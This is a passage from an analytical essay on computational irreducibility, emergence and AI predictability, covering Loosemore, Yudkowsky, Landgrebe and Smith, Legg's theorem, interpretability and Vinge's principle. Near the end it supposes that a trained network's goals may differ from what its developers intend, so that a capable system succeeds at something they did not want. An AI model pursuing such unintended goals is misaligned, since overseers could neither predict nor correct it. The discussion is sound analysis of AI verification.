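1. Bedau and Huneman rely on irreducibility to make emergent phenomena unpredictable for every possible observer.
2. On every available interpretation, irreducibility rules out only predictions that meet an extreme standard, such as covering every case, reaching indefinitely far ahead or being perfectly precise.
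3. No scientific prediction meets such a standard, yet many phenomena count as predictable.
4. An irreducible phenomenon may therefore be predictable in the ordinary sense, and irreducibility cannot supply the guarantee.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. If irreducibility means that the halting problem applies, no single algorithm predicts every case, but several algorithms might each cover a broad range. If it means that no program has a lower order of running time, the definition ignores constant factors and doesn't rule out shortcuts for short runs. If it means that exact prediction is *NP-hard*, which roughly means that no known method is fast on all large cases, approximate answers may still be easy to find.

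For the third step, Tabatabaei Ghomi uses the Brier score, which measures success in prediction as a matter of degree. The score adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened each day, then averages these sums over the days. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Over ten rainy days, a forecaster who is right on six and always 60% confident scores 0.48, while one with the same record who is always 90% confident scores 0.66.

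This leaves Bedau and Huneman with a dilemma. If emergence means that perfect prediction is impossible without simulation, every physical system is emergent, because nobody can predict even a pendulum perfectly. If they accept imperfect prediction, irreducibility no longer guarantees that prediction will fail. Bedau later suggested that emergence comes in degrees, and the philosopher Paul Hovda tried to measure it by the amount of computation a derivation needs, though he acknowledged that the result may depend on the formal language and on how one counts steps.

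The conclusion that irreducibility gives no general guarantee is sound, but some of the supporting examples are weak. In one, two programs calculate the size of a bacterial population generation by generation. Their running times grow at the same rate, but one needs fewer operations, so it finishes first and "predicts" the other. The faster program still goes through every generation, and Bedau allows simulation on a faster computer, so this is not a counterexample to his view.

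Tabatabaei Ghomi also claims that irreducibility always disappears in a coarse-grained view. The searches described earlier do not support this. Rule 30 was among the 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain, and Song and Grochow found no coarse-graining for any of the 16 with blocks of up to seven cells. Tabatabaei Ghomi's example is the trivial coarse version of Rule 110, which records only that a certain pattern never reappears. Israeli and Goldenfeld's universal automaton with permanent large-scale structures would have been a better example.

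The argument from approximation has similar limits. The travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard, asks for the shortest round trip through a set of towns. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an estimate that a computer made of all the atoms in the universe would need 10⁶² centuries to solve it for 100 towns. That is roughly the time needed to try every route. Specialised programs have found provably shortest tours of tens of thousands of towns, which supports the point that a problem can be hard in general and manageable in particular cases. But approximation can be as hard as the exact problem, because if the travel costs can be arbitrary numbers, no fast method can guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the cheapest unless P equals NP.

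For some questions, a lower standard does not help. If the centre column of Rule 30 really behaves like coin tosses, a forecaster who has not run the rule can do no better than give each colour a probability of 50%, which results in a Brier score of 0.5.

The objection that irreducibility is trivial is also weaker for computers than for physical systems. A digital program has exact states, so perfect prediction is a reasonable standard. That standard separates Rule 90, which has a shortcut, from Rule 30, which apparently has none. Irreducibility could distinguish between AI programs in the same way, but it would not show which of their large-scale features are predictable.

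### Computational sourcehood

Wolfram suggested that people seem to have free will because their decisions are irreducible. The logician Selmer Bringsjord objected that a will can appear free without being free. In response, Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, proposed a stronger notion, *computational sourcehood*. A process has this property if other systems, however long they run, can typically reproduce its outputs only by copying its relevant steps almost exactly. Irreducibility, as they understand it, mainly rules out faster methods, whereas sourcehood also rules out slow methods that work in an unrelated way.

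They illustrate it with John, a cook who sometimes makes a Canadian omelette for breakfast because he is thinking of his late wife. One night, scientists scan John and his apartment perfectly and lock a computer simulation of them in a safe. The next day, the simulation turns out to have computed his breakfast choice correctly. For Krumm and Müller, it doesn't matter whether the computer finished before or after John did. They argue that he can reasonably regard his thoughts about his wife as the source of the decision if every successful simulation must contain some counterpart of them.

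To make this precise, they consider a universal machine U that reproduces the outputs of another machine T. They conjecture that, for a large class of machines T, U must pass through states from which an observer could read off each successive state of T. Some machines must be exceptions. For example, T might calculate an enormous prime number and then stop without printing anything, and U could be built to recognise T and stop at once.

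"Read off" is hard to define. If the observer may use any computation, a machine that just counts 1, 2, 3, ... would qualify as a simulation of any machine, because the observer could take the count t and run that machine for t steps. Krumm and Müller show that this works even if the observer's computation has to be very fast. But a universal machine could simulate T faithfully while encrypting nearly all of T's memory, and then no simple method would reveal T's states.

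They therefore suggest replacing simplicity with preservation of structure, so that similar states of T correspond to similar states of U. They have not found a rigorous definition of "similar", and their 2023 paper leaves the conjecture open. Even if the conjecture is true, it limits only attempts to reproduce a system's outputs. It would not rule out a proof that a chess program never makes an illegal move, because such a proof does not reproduce the program's moves.

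The table gives the main consequence of each notion, with an example.

| Notion | What it rules out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computational irreducibility | Finding later states with substantially less work than running the process | Rule 30 from one black cell (conjectured) |
| Chaos | Long-range forecasts from an imperfectly known start | The logistic map with multiplier 4 |
| Undecidability | A single algorithm that answers every case correctly | Whether an arbitrary program ever stops |
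| High Kolmogorov complexity | A description much shorter than the object | A typical record of a million coin tosses |
| Strong emergence | Any derivation of the whole from its parts | Conscious experience, according to some philosophers |
| Weak emergence | Any derivation of the whole from its parts except by simulation | The position of a pinball (if no shortcut exists) |
| Computational sourcehood | Reproducing the outputs, even slowly, without copying the steps | John's choice of breakfast (if the conjecture is true) |

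## The argument that minds must be complex systems

Loosemore developed his argument in September 2005, in a dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the SL4 mailing list. Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), wanted to build a "Friendly" AI and to understand exactly what he was doing before he did it. His main tool was Bayesian probability theory, the mathematics of revising beliefs as evidence comes in. Loosemore believed that an AI designed from such a theory would not behave as its designer expected, and that nobody could give an absolute guarantee for any AI that worked.

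### Loosemore's premises

Loosemore never set the argument out as a list, but his posts and later writings amount to this:

1. A generally intelligent system has to form its own concepts, connect them to things in the world and revise them through experience.
2. Mechanisms that can do this have many parts that adapt to one another. Their interactions are tangled and nonlinear, which means roughly that effects are not proportional to causes and that the equations look unsolvable.
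3. Systems with such mechanisms nearly always turn out chaotic, dead or complex. A chaotic or dead system would not be intelligent, so an intelligent system is almost certainly complex.
4. Nobody can derive the overall regularities of a complex system from the rules for its parts.
5. Designers therefore cannot start from the behaviour they want and work out which parts will produce it. They have to build many systems and see what each one does.
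6. For the same reason, nobody can guarantee that the finished system will be friendly.

Loosemore thought that most systems of interacting parts are chaotic and that some are "dead", meaning they freeze in a single state soon after they start. He used the word "complex" only for the minority "on the edge of chaos", which he thought showed ordered behaviour.

The next day, Loosemore (2005), in *Re: The Relevance of Complex Systems*, presented the third step through an imaginary complexity theorist. The theorist accepted that the Bayesian core of an AI might be predictable, but expected complexity in the parts that learn, sense and act. An AI that was Bayesian both in its smallest parts and as a whole, which Loosemore called a freak, would be unlike every complex system studied so far. The theorist challenged Yudkowsky to show a working example.

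Yudkowsky took this for an argument from chaos theory, but Loosemore answered that chaos theory has no relevance to AI. In a later discussion, Loosemore also declined to base his case for complexity on the claim that tasks such as planning need complicated algorithms that nobody can prove correct. Planning algorithms keep improving, so a critic could always reply that the difficulty was temporary. He argued instead that the designs AI researchers propose contain the same kinds of ingredients that produce complexity in other systems, especially when those designs include learning.

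An argument from resemblance can support at most a strong expectation that a general intelligence would be complex, not the claim that every possible one must be. In a postscript in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, Loosemore (2006) saw overwhelming indications that a full Bayesian AI would be complex, but allowed that "it might not be the case". He later conceded that no fixed list of features always produces complexity.

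Some tangled, nonlinear systems have regularities that anyone can derive from the parts. In the memory network that John Hopfield described in 1982, each unit has the state +1 or −1. The units take turns. Each one adds up the weighted signals from all the others and adopts the sign of the total. Hopfield defined an "energy" for the whole network,

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

where sᵢ is the state of unit i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, which is the same in both directions. If the signals reaching unit i add up to hᵢ and the unit flips, E falls by 2|hᵢ|. The energy can never rise, and the network has only finitely many states, so it must come to rest. Its resting state serves as a recalled memory. Loosemore would have to count such a network as dead, yet it does a simple kind of mental work. His three categories are therefore less exclusive than the argument needs, although a memory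 network is a long way from a mind.

### The global-local disconnect

Loosemore called the gap between the parts and the whole the *global-local disconnect*. His example was the Game of Life. He believed that no set of equations could take the game's rule as input and give descriptions of all its regular forms as output, including gliders and *glider guns*, which are patterns that send out a stream of gliders.

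That claim is too strong if taken literally. A program could work through every finite pattern, run each one for more and more steps, and print any that returned to its original shape. It would eventually list every glider-like pattern, and a slightly different test would find the guns. But the program would find these patterns by running them, which fits Bedau's definition of weak emergence. A more modest version of Loosemore's point still holds, because nobody can find the glider just by inspecting the rule.

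This difficulty affects discovery much more than proof. Once somebody has noticed a glider, for example, they can easily prove how it will move. Loosemore's conclusion about design therefore follows from the disconnect more directly than his conclusion about guarantees. To rule out guarantees, he would also have to show that nobody can prove the relevant facts about a system after building it, and he gave no argument for that. He limited the claim in one sentence to guarantees obtained "the way you are trying to do it", but dropped the restriction in the next.

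The disconnect could be a serious problem for designers. Loosemore later imagined a mind whose concepts compete, combine and multiply in ways that look sensible, except for about 1% of the mechanism, which seems to serve no purpose. An engineer who left out that 1% might lose most of the intelligence. The engineer could not tell from the missing behaviour which mechanism to put back, and would have to search through an enormous number of candidates. Loosemore thought it safest to stay close to the human design, since evolution had already done that search.

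### Yudkowsky's challenge

Yudkowsky asked for one piece of technical understanding from Loosemore's field that would help anyone make "better-than-random guesses about specific observable outcomes". Loosemore refused and said he was criticising a whole approach. Yudkowsky had also offered to show how a Bayesian system with infinite computing power would handle any subtlety of intelligence that Loosemore could name. Loosemore compared him to the followers of Ptolemy, who explained the planets' movements by adding circles upon circles, called epicycles. He replied that they could have made the same offer with infinitely many epicycles and still been wrong about what moves the planets.

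Yudkowsky answered that ellipses are better than epicycles because they are simpler. Suppose that planets move in ellipses but ellipses take too much computation to calculate. An astronomer would then have to approximate them with epicycles, and would do it better knowing that the orbits were ellipses. In the same way, an engineer who lacks the computing power for exact Bayesian reasoning can still use it as the standard for methods that need less computation.

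That is a good defence of Bayesian theory as a standard, but it doesn't explain how to find a mechanism that approximates it with little computation, which was Loosemore's worry. But Yudkowsky's request did expose a weakness in Loosemore's argument. Unless someone can tell in advance which mechanisms will produce complexity, "chaotic, dead or complex" fits almost any result. Loosemore's main historical evidence was that for fifty years AI projects had kept starting well and then stalling, but slow computers would have produced much the same record.

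### Wilson's reply about goals

Michael Wilson, who spoke partly for SIAI, joined the debate later that month with *RE: Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?* (Wilson, 2005). He agreed that predicting everything an advanced AI would think or do is impossible, but argued that safety doesn't require it. In his view, designers need to show only that the system's targets will never drift out of a certain region. He was happy for all kinds of complexity to occur within that limit.

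Wilson wanted what this report calls an invariant, like the legality of the chess program's moves. Wilson added that a system can be complex in some respects and not in others, as plenty of existing technology is. If that is right, Loosemore's sixth step does not follow from the fourth, because one crucial fact about a system may be provable even if nobody can derive most of its behaviour.

But Wilson's approach requires the AI to be "causally clean" and Bayesian from the ground up, with strict limits on how its components interact, so that any combination of rational components is itself rational. He found that the most powerful techniques he knew, including some neural networks, were hard or impossible to use under these conditions. He thought acceptable replacements existed, but said this was only his opinion. The theory so far seemed to work for machines with unlimited computing power,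 and he was still looking for a version that a real computer could run.

He also admitted that engineers could probably build a general AI without any of this, given enough brute force, neuroscience or luck, but he thought it would be a very bad idea. The developers of today's leading systems have largely taken that route. Their trained networks have no separate, labelled component that holds the system's goals. Wilson's reply therefore shows that a complex system can come with a guarantee, but it doesn't provide one for these networks.

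### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility claim

Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist and entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith begin from a premise much like Loosemore's and reach a far stronger conclusion. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that engineers will never build a machine with general abilities even at the level of a crow. In simplified form, the argument runs:

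1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to that of humans.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

They argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, as a general solution to the halting problem is, and compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They define a complex system as one with properties such as constant exchange of energy with its surroundings, dependence on context and a changing set of possible states, a definition that all organisms meet.

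Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that nobody can obtain a brain's equations and starting state, since an exact physical description would have to cover about 10²⁶ interacting particles as well as the brain's surroundings. They explain that their claim concerns the availability of models, not computing speed, and they do not say that a brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if somebody had this information. Their argument is therefore different from one based on computational irreducibility. Rule 30, for example, may be irreducible even though a perfect model of it fits on one line.

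The 2026 paper bases the argument on *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic, for a given quantity, if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a non-ergodic gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins and loses equally often loses about 5% a round, because a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, a $100 stake has grown to about $13,000 on average, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

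Training a neural network reduces its average error on past examples, but this average reliably predicts future error only if future examples come from the same source. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the source keeps changing and low error on past examples does not guarantee low error on future ones.

A few lines of arithmetic describe the gamble completely, which is evidence against a simple version of this argument. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is a simple case and say that real complex systems are different, but then something other than non-ergodicity must make brains impossible to model. Success is also possible without a guarantee. People cope with unfamiliar situations too, and Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to do so without preparation. Because they regard the mind as entirely physical,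 they need a further reason why no machine could have a mechanism with the same ability.

### Rapaport's objections

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2024) accepts that scientists may not currently know how to model complex systems fully. But Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger claim that no method could ever exist, and they have no proof of it comparable to the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. They say that a new method would require a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and they cite physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg, who thought it would never come. Rapaport points out that before Newton and Leibniz, people could have dismissed calculus in the same way.

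The fourth premise may also be true only by definition. Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model predictively. Stefan Thurner and colleagues, whose textbook Landgrebe and Smith rely on most, explicitly deny that complex systems are incomprehensible. The fourth premise is trivial if "complex" means "impossible to model", but then nobody has shown that the brain is complex. If "complex" instead means having a list of physical properties, the brain plainly qualifies, but the fourth premise needs a proof.

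Rapaport's most damaging objection is to the second premise. AI researchers want to reproduce cognition, and they need not copy the human brain to do it. He distinguishes emulation, which copies a system's internal procedure, from simulation, which only has to give the same results. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." There is also no standard human brain to copy, and an AI would only have to fall somewhere within the range of human ability.

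Its models wouldn't have to be perfect, either. A self-driving car would be useful if it caused fewer serious accidents than human drivers do. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable. Rapaport adds that every model leaves things out, and that people would be overwhelmed if theirs included everything. A balloonist, for instance, is better off not tracking the atoms of gas in the balloon.

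This last objection counts against the claim that AGI is impossible, but it is less reassuring about safety. A generally intelligent AI may make occasional mistakes, while strict verification requires proof that it will make none. Landgrebe and Smith could therefore be wrong that AGI is impossible and still be right that nobody can prove its behaviour safe in an open environment.

### What trained networks have settled

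Loosemore agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that nobody can derive a mind's behaviour from its parts. They disagree about whether engineers can build a system whose behaviour they cannot derive. Loosemore wrote that they can if they work by experiment, and modern AI largely supports his view. Developers of language models chose a structure, trained it, measured the result and tried again, rather than calculating the weights from a theory of conversation.

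Researchers have also found overall regularities by measurement. The best known are *scaling laws*, formulas that relate a network's error to its size and the amount of training data. *Complex Systems View of Large-Scale AI systems*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, traces this work back to 1994 and asks whether researchers could find similar laws for more complicated behaviour, including behaviour relevant to safety. These laws partly meet Yudkowsky's request for useful predictions, but they came from measuring networks, not from a general theory of complexity.

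Loosemore's more specific expectations were less accurate. He doubted that researchers would get far by starting with a tidy design and extending it, and he recommended imitating human cognition closely. The talk attributes the recent leap in performance to scale, and adds that even simpler kinds of network improve a great deal when enlarged. The success of experiment also doesn't prove that derivation is impossible. Engineers built steam engines before physicists developed a theory of heat.

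The same developments are much more awkward for Landgrebe and Smith. Their book came out in August 2022 and included a chapter entitled "Why machines will not master human language". They wrote that it was impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, and their developers did not start from a predictive model of the brain.

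In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith replied that the tests used to measure this progress are unreliable. In February OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several developers' models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. On a harder test designed to prevent this, leading models at first solved about 23% of the problems, while similar models had solved more than 70% on the old one. Landgrebe and Smith concede that part of the gap exists because the new test is harder, and that flawed tests "do not by themselves supply an empirical case" against the possibility of AGI.

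Landgrebe and Smith also predict that properly designed tests will show machines failing on material absent from their training data. The new method for the Fourier transform, described earlier, is strong evidence against this, because nobody had found it in sixty years and so it could not have been in any model's training data. They might answer that mathematics, unlike daily life, has fixed rules, and they still maintain that no training data could capture practical, largely unconscious skills. That position is narrower than the one in their book. The premise that engineers must emulate the brain to match its general abilities now looks very weak.

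### Language models trained on cellular automata

The success of language models doesn't show whether complexity contributed to it. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, tested part of this question by training versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on elementary cellular automata, using a single rule for each model. They started the automaton from a random row, ran it for 1,000 steps and cut out windows of 60 successive rows, each 100 cells wide. The model learned to predict either the next row or the row five steps ahead.

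They then froze the inner layers and retrained only the input and output layers on four new tasks. Two were puzzles about sequences of shapes, an easy one in which only the colours changed and a hard one in which the shapes also turned and moved. The third was to predict the next move in chess games between strong players, and the fourth was to find the best move in Nim, a game of taking objects from heaps. If the frozen layers had learned something general from the automaton, the network should do better at these tasks.

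The researchers measured the complexity of each rule's output mainly by *Lempel-Ziv complexity*, which counts the different substrings in a sequence and is low for repetitive patterns. They measured performance by accuracy for chess, and by how quickly a network reached 80% accuracy for the puzzles and 20% for Nim. A correlation of 1 would mean that performance rose exactly in line with complexity, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

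| Task | Correlation with complexity | Share of variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzle | 0.73 | 54% |
| Hard puzzle | 0.39 | 15% |
| Chess | 0.44 | 19% |
| Nim | 0.63 | 40% |

All four correlations were statistically significant, but on the hard puzzle and chess most of the variation had other causes. Networks trained on uniform or repetitive rules did worse on average, and so did networks trained on some chaotic rules, including 105, 146 and 150. Zhang and colleagues concluded that there is a "sweet spot" between order and randomness. When they shuffled the time order of the rows, the networks learned the easy puzzle much more slowly, and some never reached 80%.

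Networks trained on more complex rules also paid more attention to the preceding ten rows (a correlation of 0.66), even though the current row is enough to determine the next one. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that these roundabout solutions are what carried over to other tasks. They also suggest that creating intelligence "may require only exposure to complexity", but that is a large step from their results, since the networks mostly failed to exceed 20% accuracy at Nim.

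The experiment has a more basic limitation as evidence for the necessity claim. It varied the complexity of the training data but did not measure whether the trained networks were themselves complex or irreducible, and a simple network might also benefit from complex data.

Lempel-Ziv complexity is also a poor guide to irreducibility. Rule 150 makes a cell black if an odd number of the three cells above it are black. From a random start its rows look random, but it has a shortcut much like Rule 90's. After 1,024 steps, a cell's colour depends on just three cells in the starting row: the one in the same position and the ones 1,024 places to its left and right. Rule 105 produces the same pattern with the colours reversed in every other row. At least two of the poorly performing chaotic rules are therefore easy to predict with the right method, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that these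 rules may be too random to predict. The experiment supports a link between varied, structured data and useful learning, but it has little bearing on whether a mind can have shortcuts.

### Excess complexity as an obstacle

Complexity might also limit intelligence. In *Over the Edge of Chaos?* (*IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics*), Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) propose that an AI system that becomes too complex may stop improving or become erratic. Their simulation used imaginary test scores between 0 and 1 rather than an actual AI system.

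In a 2024 preprint of the paper, the average score represents both the system's capability and its complexity. While the average is below 0.8, each score tends to rise by a small random amount. Above 0.8, the scores jump about at random with no upward trend. The researchers tested a program that tried to detect this change within ten time steps, and it succeeded in about 63% of runs with two scores and 96% with twenty.

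The detection method might help monitor real systems for sudden instability. But the simulation is not evidence that such instability occurs, because the researchers wrote the instability into its rules and, as they acknowledge, chose the threshold of 0.8 arbitrarily. Treating test scores as a measure of complexity also assumes the connection between capability and complexity that Loosemore was trying to establish. In 2024 the researchers thought that language models would probably level off before becoming complex enough to be unstable, because they could not really reason or plan. Levine's example of a model that found a gap in a published proof suggests otherwise.

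## Arguments that capability itself brings irreducibility

Loosemore inferred complexity from the kinds of mechanism a mind seems to need. Other writers start from what a capable system can do. They argue that any system that can predict widely, find answers nobody else has found, or act in a rich environment must be too complicated to explain or impossible to forecast, whatever its parts are.

### Legg's theorem on prediction

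In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved the most exact result of this kind. He studied programs that see the start of an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next symbol. A predictor *learns* a sequence if, from some point on, every prediction is right. Legg gave predictors unlimited time, memory and data. He considered only sequences that some program can print, and measured their complexity by the length of the shortest such program (Kolmogorov complexity).

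No predictor can learn all of these sequences, because for any predictor we can build a sequence whose next symbol is always the opposite of its prediction. For example, a predictor might start by predicting 0 and afterwards always predict that the last symbol will repeat. The sequence then starts with 1. The predictor next predicts 1, so the second symbol is 0, and the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0. The predictor gets every symbol wrong, even though the pattern is very simple.

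Legg's theorem follows in a few steps:

1. Let p be a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity n or less.
2. Let ω be the sequence that always does the opposite of what p predicts. Since p is wrong at every step, it does not learn ω.
3. The complexity of ω must therefore be more than n.
4. A program for ω needs only a copy of p and some fixed instructions for reversing its answers. If those instructions take c bits, the complexity of ω is at most K(p) + c, where K(p) is the length of the shortest program for p.
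5. So K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that covers every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must therefore be about a million bits long. Legg's construction of such a predictor runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and follows one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some of those programs stall permanently, and to determine when to stop waiting for them, the predictor stores the exact number of programs that print forever. That number takes up about n bits, nearly the whole length of the predictor.

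Legg then showed that, for large n, no particular program can be proved to learn every sequence of complexity up to n. Suppose a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, proves nothing false. A program could go through all the system's proofs in order until it found one showing that some predictor learns all these sequences, and then print that predictor. The search program would need to contain only a description of the formal system and n. If the description takes 1,000 bits and n is a million, which takes 20 binary digits to write, a program of little more than 1,000 bits would print a predictor whose complexity cannot be much less than a million bits. This is impossible, because a predictor's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so no such proof exists. Legg estimated that the limit applies from an n of about 1,000.

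The blog post *On the possible futility of friendly AI research* cites Legg for the claim that nobody can prove that sufficiently powerful algorithms work. It concludes that the first superintelligence will probably appear by luck rather than careful design.

### What the theorem leaves open

Legg's theorem concerns a worst case, in which the predictor must learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including the one built to defeat it. People could not pass that test either, since a program that simulated a person's guesses could always output the opposite. A machine could therefore match an educated adult on every ordinary test without being the kind of predictor the theorem describes.

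Legg also proved that simple predictors can learn some extremely complex sequences. A sequence of a billion random bits followed by endless 0s has a complexity of about a billion bits, but a program that always predicts 0 will learn it. A slightly more elaborate program can learn any sequence that repeats a block, however long and irregular the block is.

More importantly for irreducibility, the theorem limits the length of a program, and a short program can take a very long time to run. Legg described a fixed predictor, short enough to fit on a page, that learns every sequence whose nth symbol some program can print within 2ⁿ steps. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and uses the first one that matches those symbols to predict the next. After 100 symbols, this takes about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. Bill Hibbard's slides for *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*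 cite an estimate that the universe has performed fewer than 10¹²⁰ operations, and 2ⁿ exceeds that number once n passes 400. In principle, then, this simple predictor can learn every sequence that anything in the universe could generate, and the sequences that require complex predictors are ones that nobody could compute in practice.

Legg noted that the argument also works for measures of complexity that include time, because reversing a prediction takes almost no computation. A predictor that learns every sequence whose symbols each take up to t steps must sometimes take about t steps or more. This result is closer to irreducibility, but like the time hierarchy theorem, it gives the time needed to cover all cases together and does not show that any particular prediction lacks a faster method.

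The limit on proof is also narrow. It rules out proving that a program will eventually learn everything up to complexity n, which is a claim about the program's power. A programmer might still be able to prove that the same program never deletes a file.

Legg played down the practical importance of the result in the comments on *2 Futures* (2009), a blog post that had criticised it. The post proposed a simple algorithm that would learn any sequence if given enough time. Legg replied that this fails for any fixed time limit, because some sequences take longer and longer to compute. But he advised anyone building an AI of roughly human level, "don't worry about the result", because the theoretical problems disappear once there is a computable limit on computing time. He also denied having concluded that AI must be an experimental science, and asked what guarantee an algorithm found by experiment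 would have. But he came close to that conclusion in his paper, where he predicted that work on very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour".

The theorem is sound, but it only weakly supports the claim that general intelligence requires computational irreducibility. It shows that a predictor with wide enough coverage must be long, but a long program may still have shortcuts.

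### The compression argument

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott apply a similar idea to real networks in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They doubt that anyone could explain a large model briefly enough for a person to follow. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An advanced model's abilities are contained in its weights, which fill terabytes.
2. An explanation that a person can keep in mind has to fit in about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
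3. If so short an explanation captured the model's behaviour, engineers could probably build a far smaller and more efficient model to do the same job.
4. Large models seem to need their size, so there is probably no such explanation.

They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago. They also argue that a summary of a model leaves out the rare cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that these cases are often the dangerous ones.

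The size of the file is a poor measure of how much there is to explain. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so the rules of chess, the training program and the starting value for its random choices determine all its weights, provided the hardware gives repeatable results. Together, these three items describe the weights completely and are much shorter. But they do not yield a smaller chess program, because anyone who wanted a move would have to repeat the training. They also give almost no insight into why AlphaZero prefers one move to another. A short description can therefore be slow to use and hard to understand, which weakens the third premise. The saving would be much smaller for a language model, because the description would have to include its training text.

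A better reply is that people can explain one property of a model without reproducing everything the model does. Suppose a bank uses a network to decide on loans, and one of its inputs is the applicant's sex. If every weight leading from that input is zero, changing the input can't change the decision. This one-line proof covers every applicant, however large the network is, though nobody could rebuild the network from it. The proof doesn't rule out that the network might infer the applicant's sex from other inputs.

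Honesty, for example, is much harder than this, because it might depend on a large part of the network and have no short explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott still expect researchers to make progress on such properties by studying patterns of activity across many nodes. They compare this to meteorology, which does not follow individual molecules, and say higher-level analysis is often enough to predict what a complex system will do. They also report that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests some of those terabytes are redundant.

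The compression argument is a good reason to doubt that anyone will ever hold a complete explanation of a large model in mind. But it does not concern running time, so it does not support the claim that capable systems are computationally irreducible.

### Would a predictable machine be useless?

People build intelligent machines to get answers they do not already have. If someone could predict a machine's answers with little computation, they could use the prediction instead of running the machine. It seems to follow that any machine worth running has no shortcut for predicting its answers.

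A 2008 version of this argument applies it to planning. With ten choices at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 3,000 years. On this view, a program looking for the best plan can save much of that work only by discarding some plans that might have been good.

Some planning problems, however, can be solved with far less computation than checking every plan would take, with no risk of missing the best one. Suppose a program must find the cheapest journey of twenty stages through a network of 1,000 towns, with ten roads leading out of each. After each stage, it needs to store only the cheapest way of reaching each town, because a more expensive way of reaching the same town at the same stage can never lead to a better plan. This takes at most 20 × 1,000 × 10 = 200,000 comparisons and still finds the best journey. No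 known method solves the travelling salesman problem as fast as this. The amount of computation a planner needs depends on the structure of the problem, and intelligence often consists in finding that structure.

The general argument also depends on mistakenly equating having no known shortcut with having no shortcut. The n log n method for the Fourier transform was useful to engineers for sixty years before OpenAI's models found the faster one described earlier. A machine can also be useful because it is cheaper or quicker than a person. A pocket calculator is useful for this reason, yet its manufacturer can prove that its division circuit is correct for every pair of numbers.

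A narrower version of the argument succeeds. An educated adult with enough paper can follow any exact list of instructions, such as working out Rule 30 row by row, and a machine with the same general abilities should be able to do so too. If an idealised machine makes no errors and can run any program of length n for up to n² steps, the reasoning behind the time hierarchy theorem implies that no forecaster can predict all its answers in substantially fewer steps. General competence in this idealised form therefore brings some irreducibility. But an ordinary computer has it for the same reason, and engineers can still prove that particular programs on it are correct. The result also doesn't show that the machine would be hard to predict when it is doing tasks other than running such programs.

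### Predicting the win but not the moves

Yudkowsky's version of the argument is named after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a reference website on mathematics and AI, explains that anyone who writes a superhuman chess program cannot predict its exact moves without a machine's help. A programmer who could predict every move could play as well as the program by making the same moves.

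As the programmer becomes more confident that the program is strong, its next move becomes harder to guess but its victory becomes more certain. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers knew that it would choose moves leading to positions it ranked highly, so they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves.

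This kind of unpredictability depends on who is predicting. A stronger program might find Deep Blue's move with a small fraction of the search, so the programmers' inability to predict the move does not show that Deep Blue was irreducible.

Arbital extends the principle to AI systems that design their successors or rewrite their own code. Whoever approves the new design can't know exactly what the successor will observe, compute or do, so their confidence has to come from more general knowledge, above all of what the successor is trying to achieve. Deep Blue's programmers knew what it was trying to achieve because they wrote the rules it used to score positions, but the developers of a trained network don't write its goals in this way. If they are wrong about those goals, they can expect a highly capable system to succeed at something they did not want.

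### Wolfram on capability and trainability

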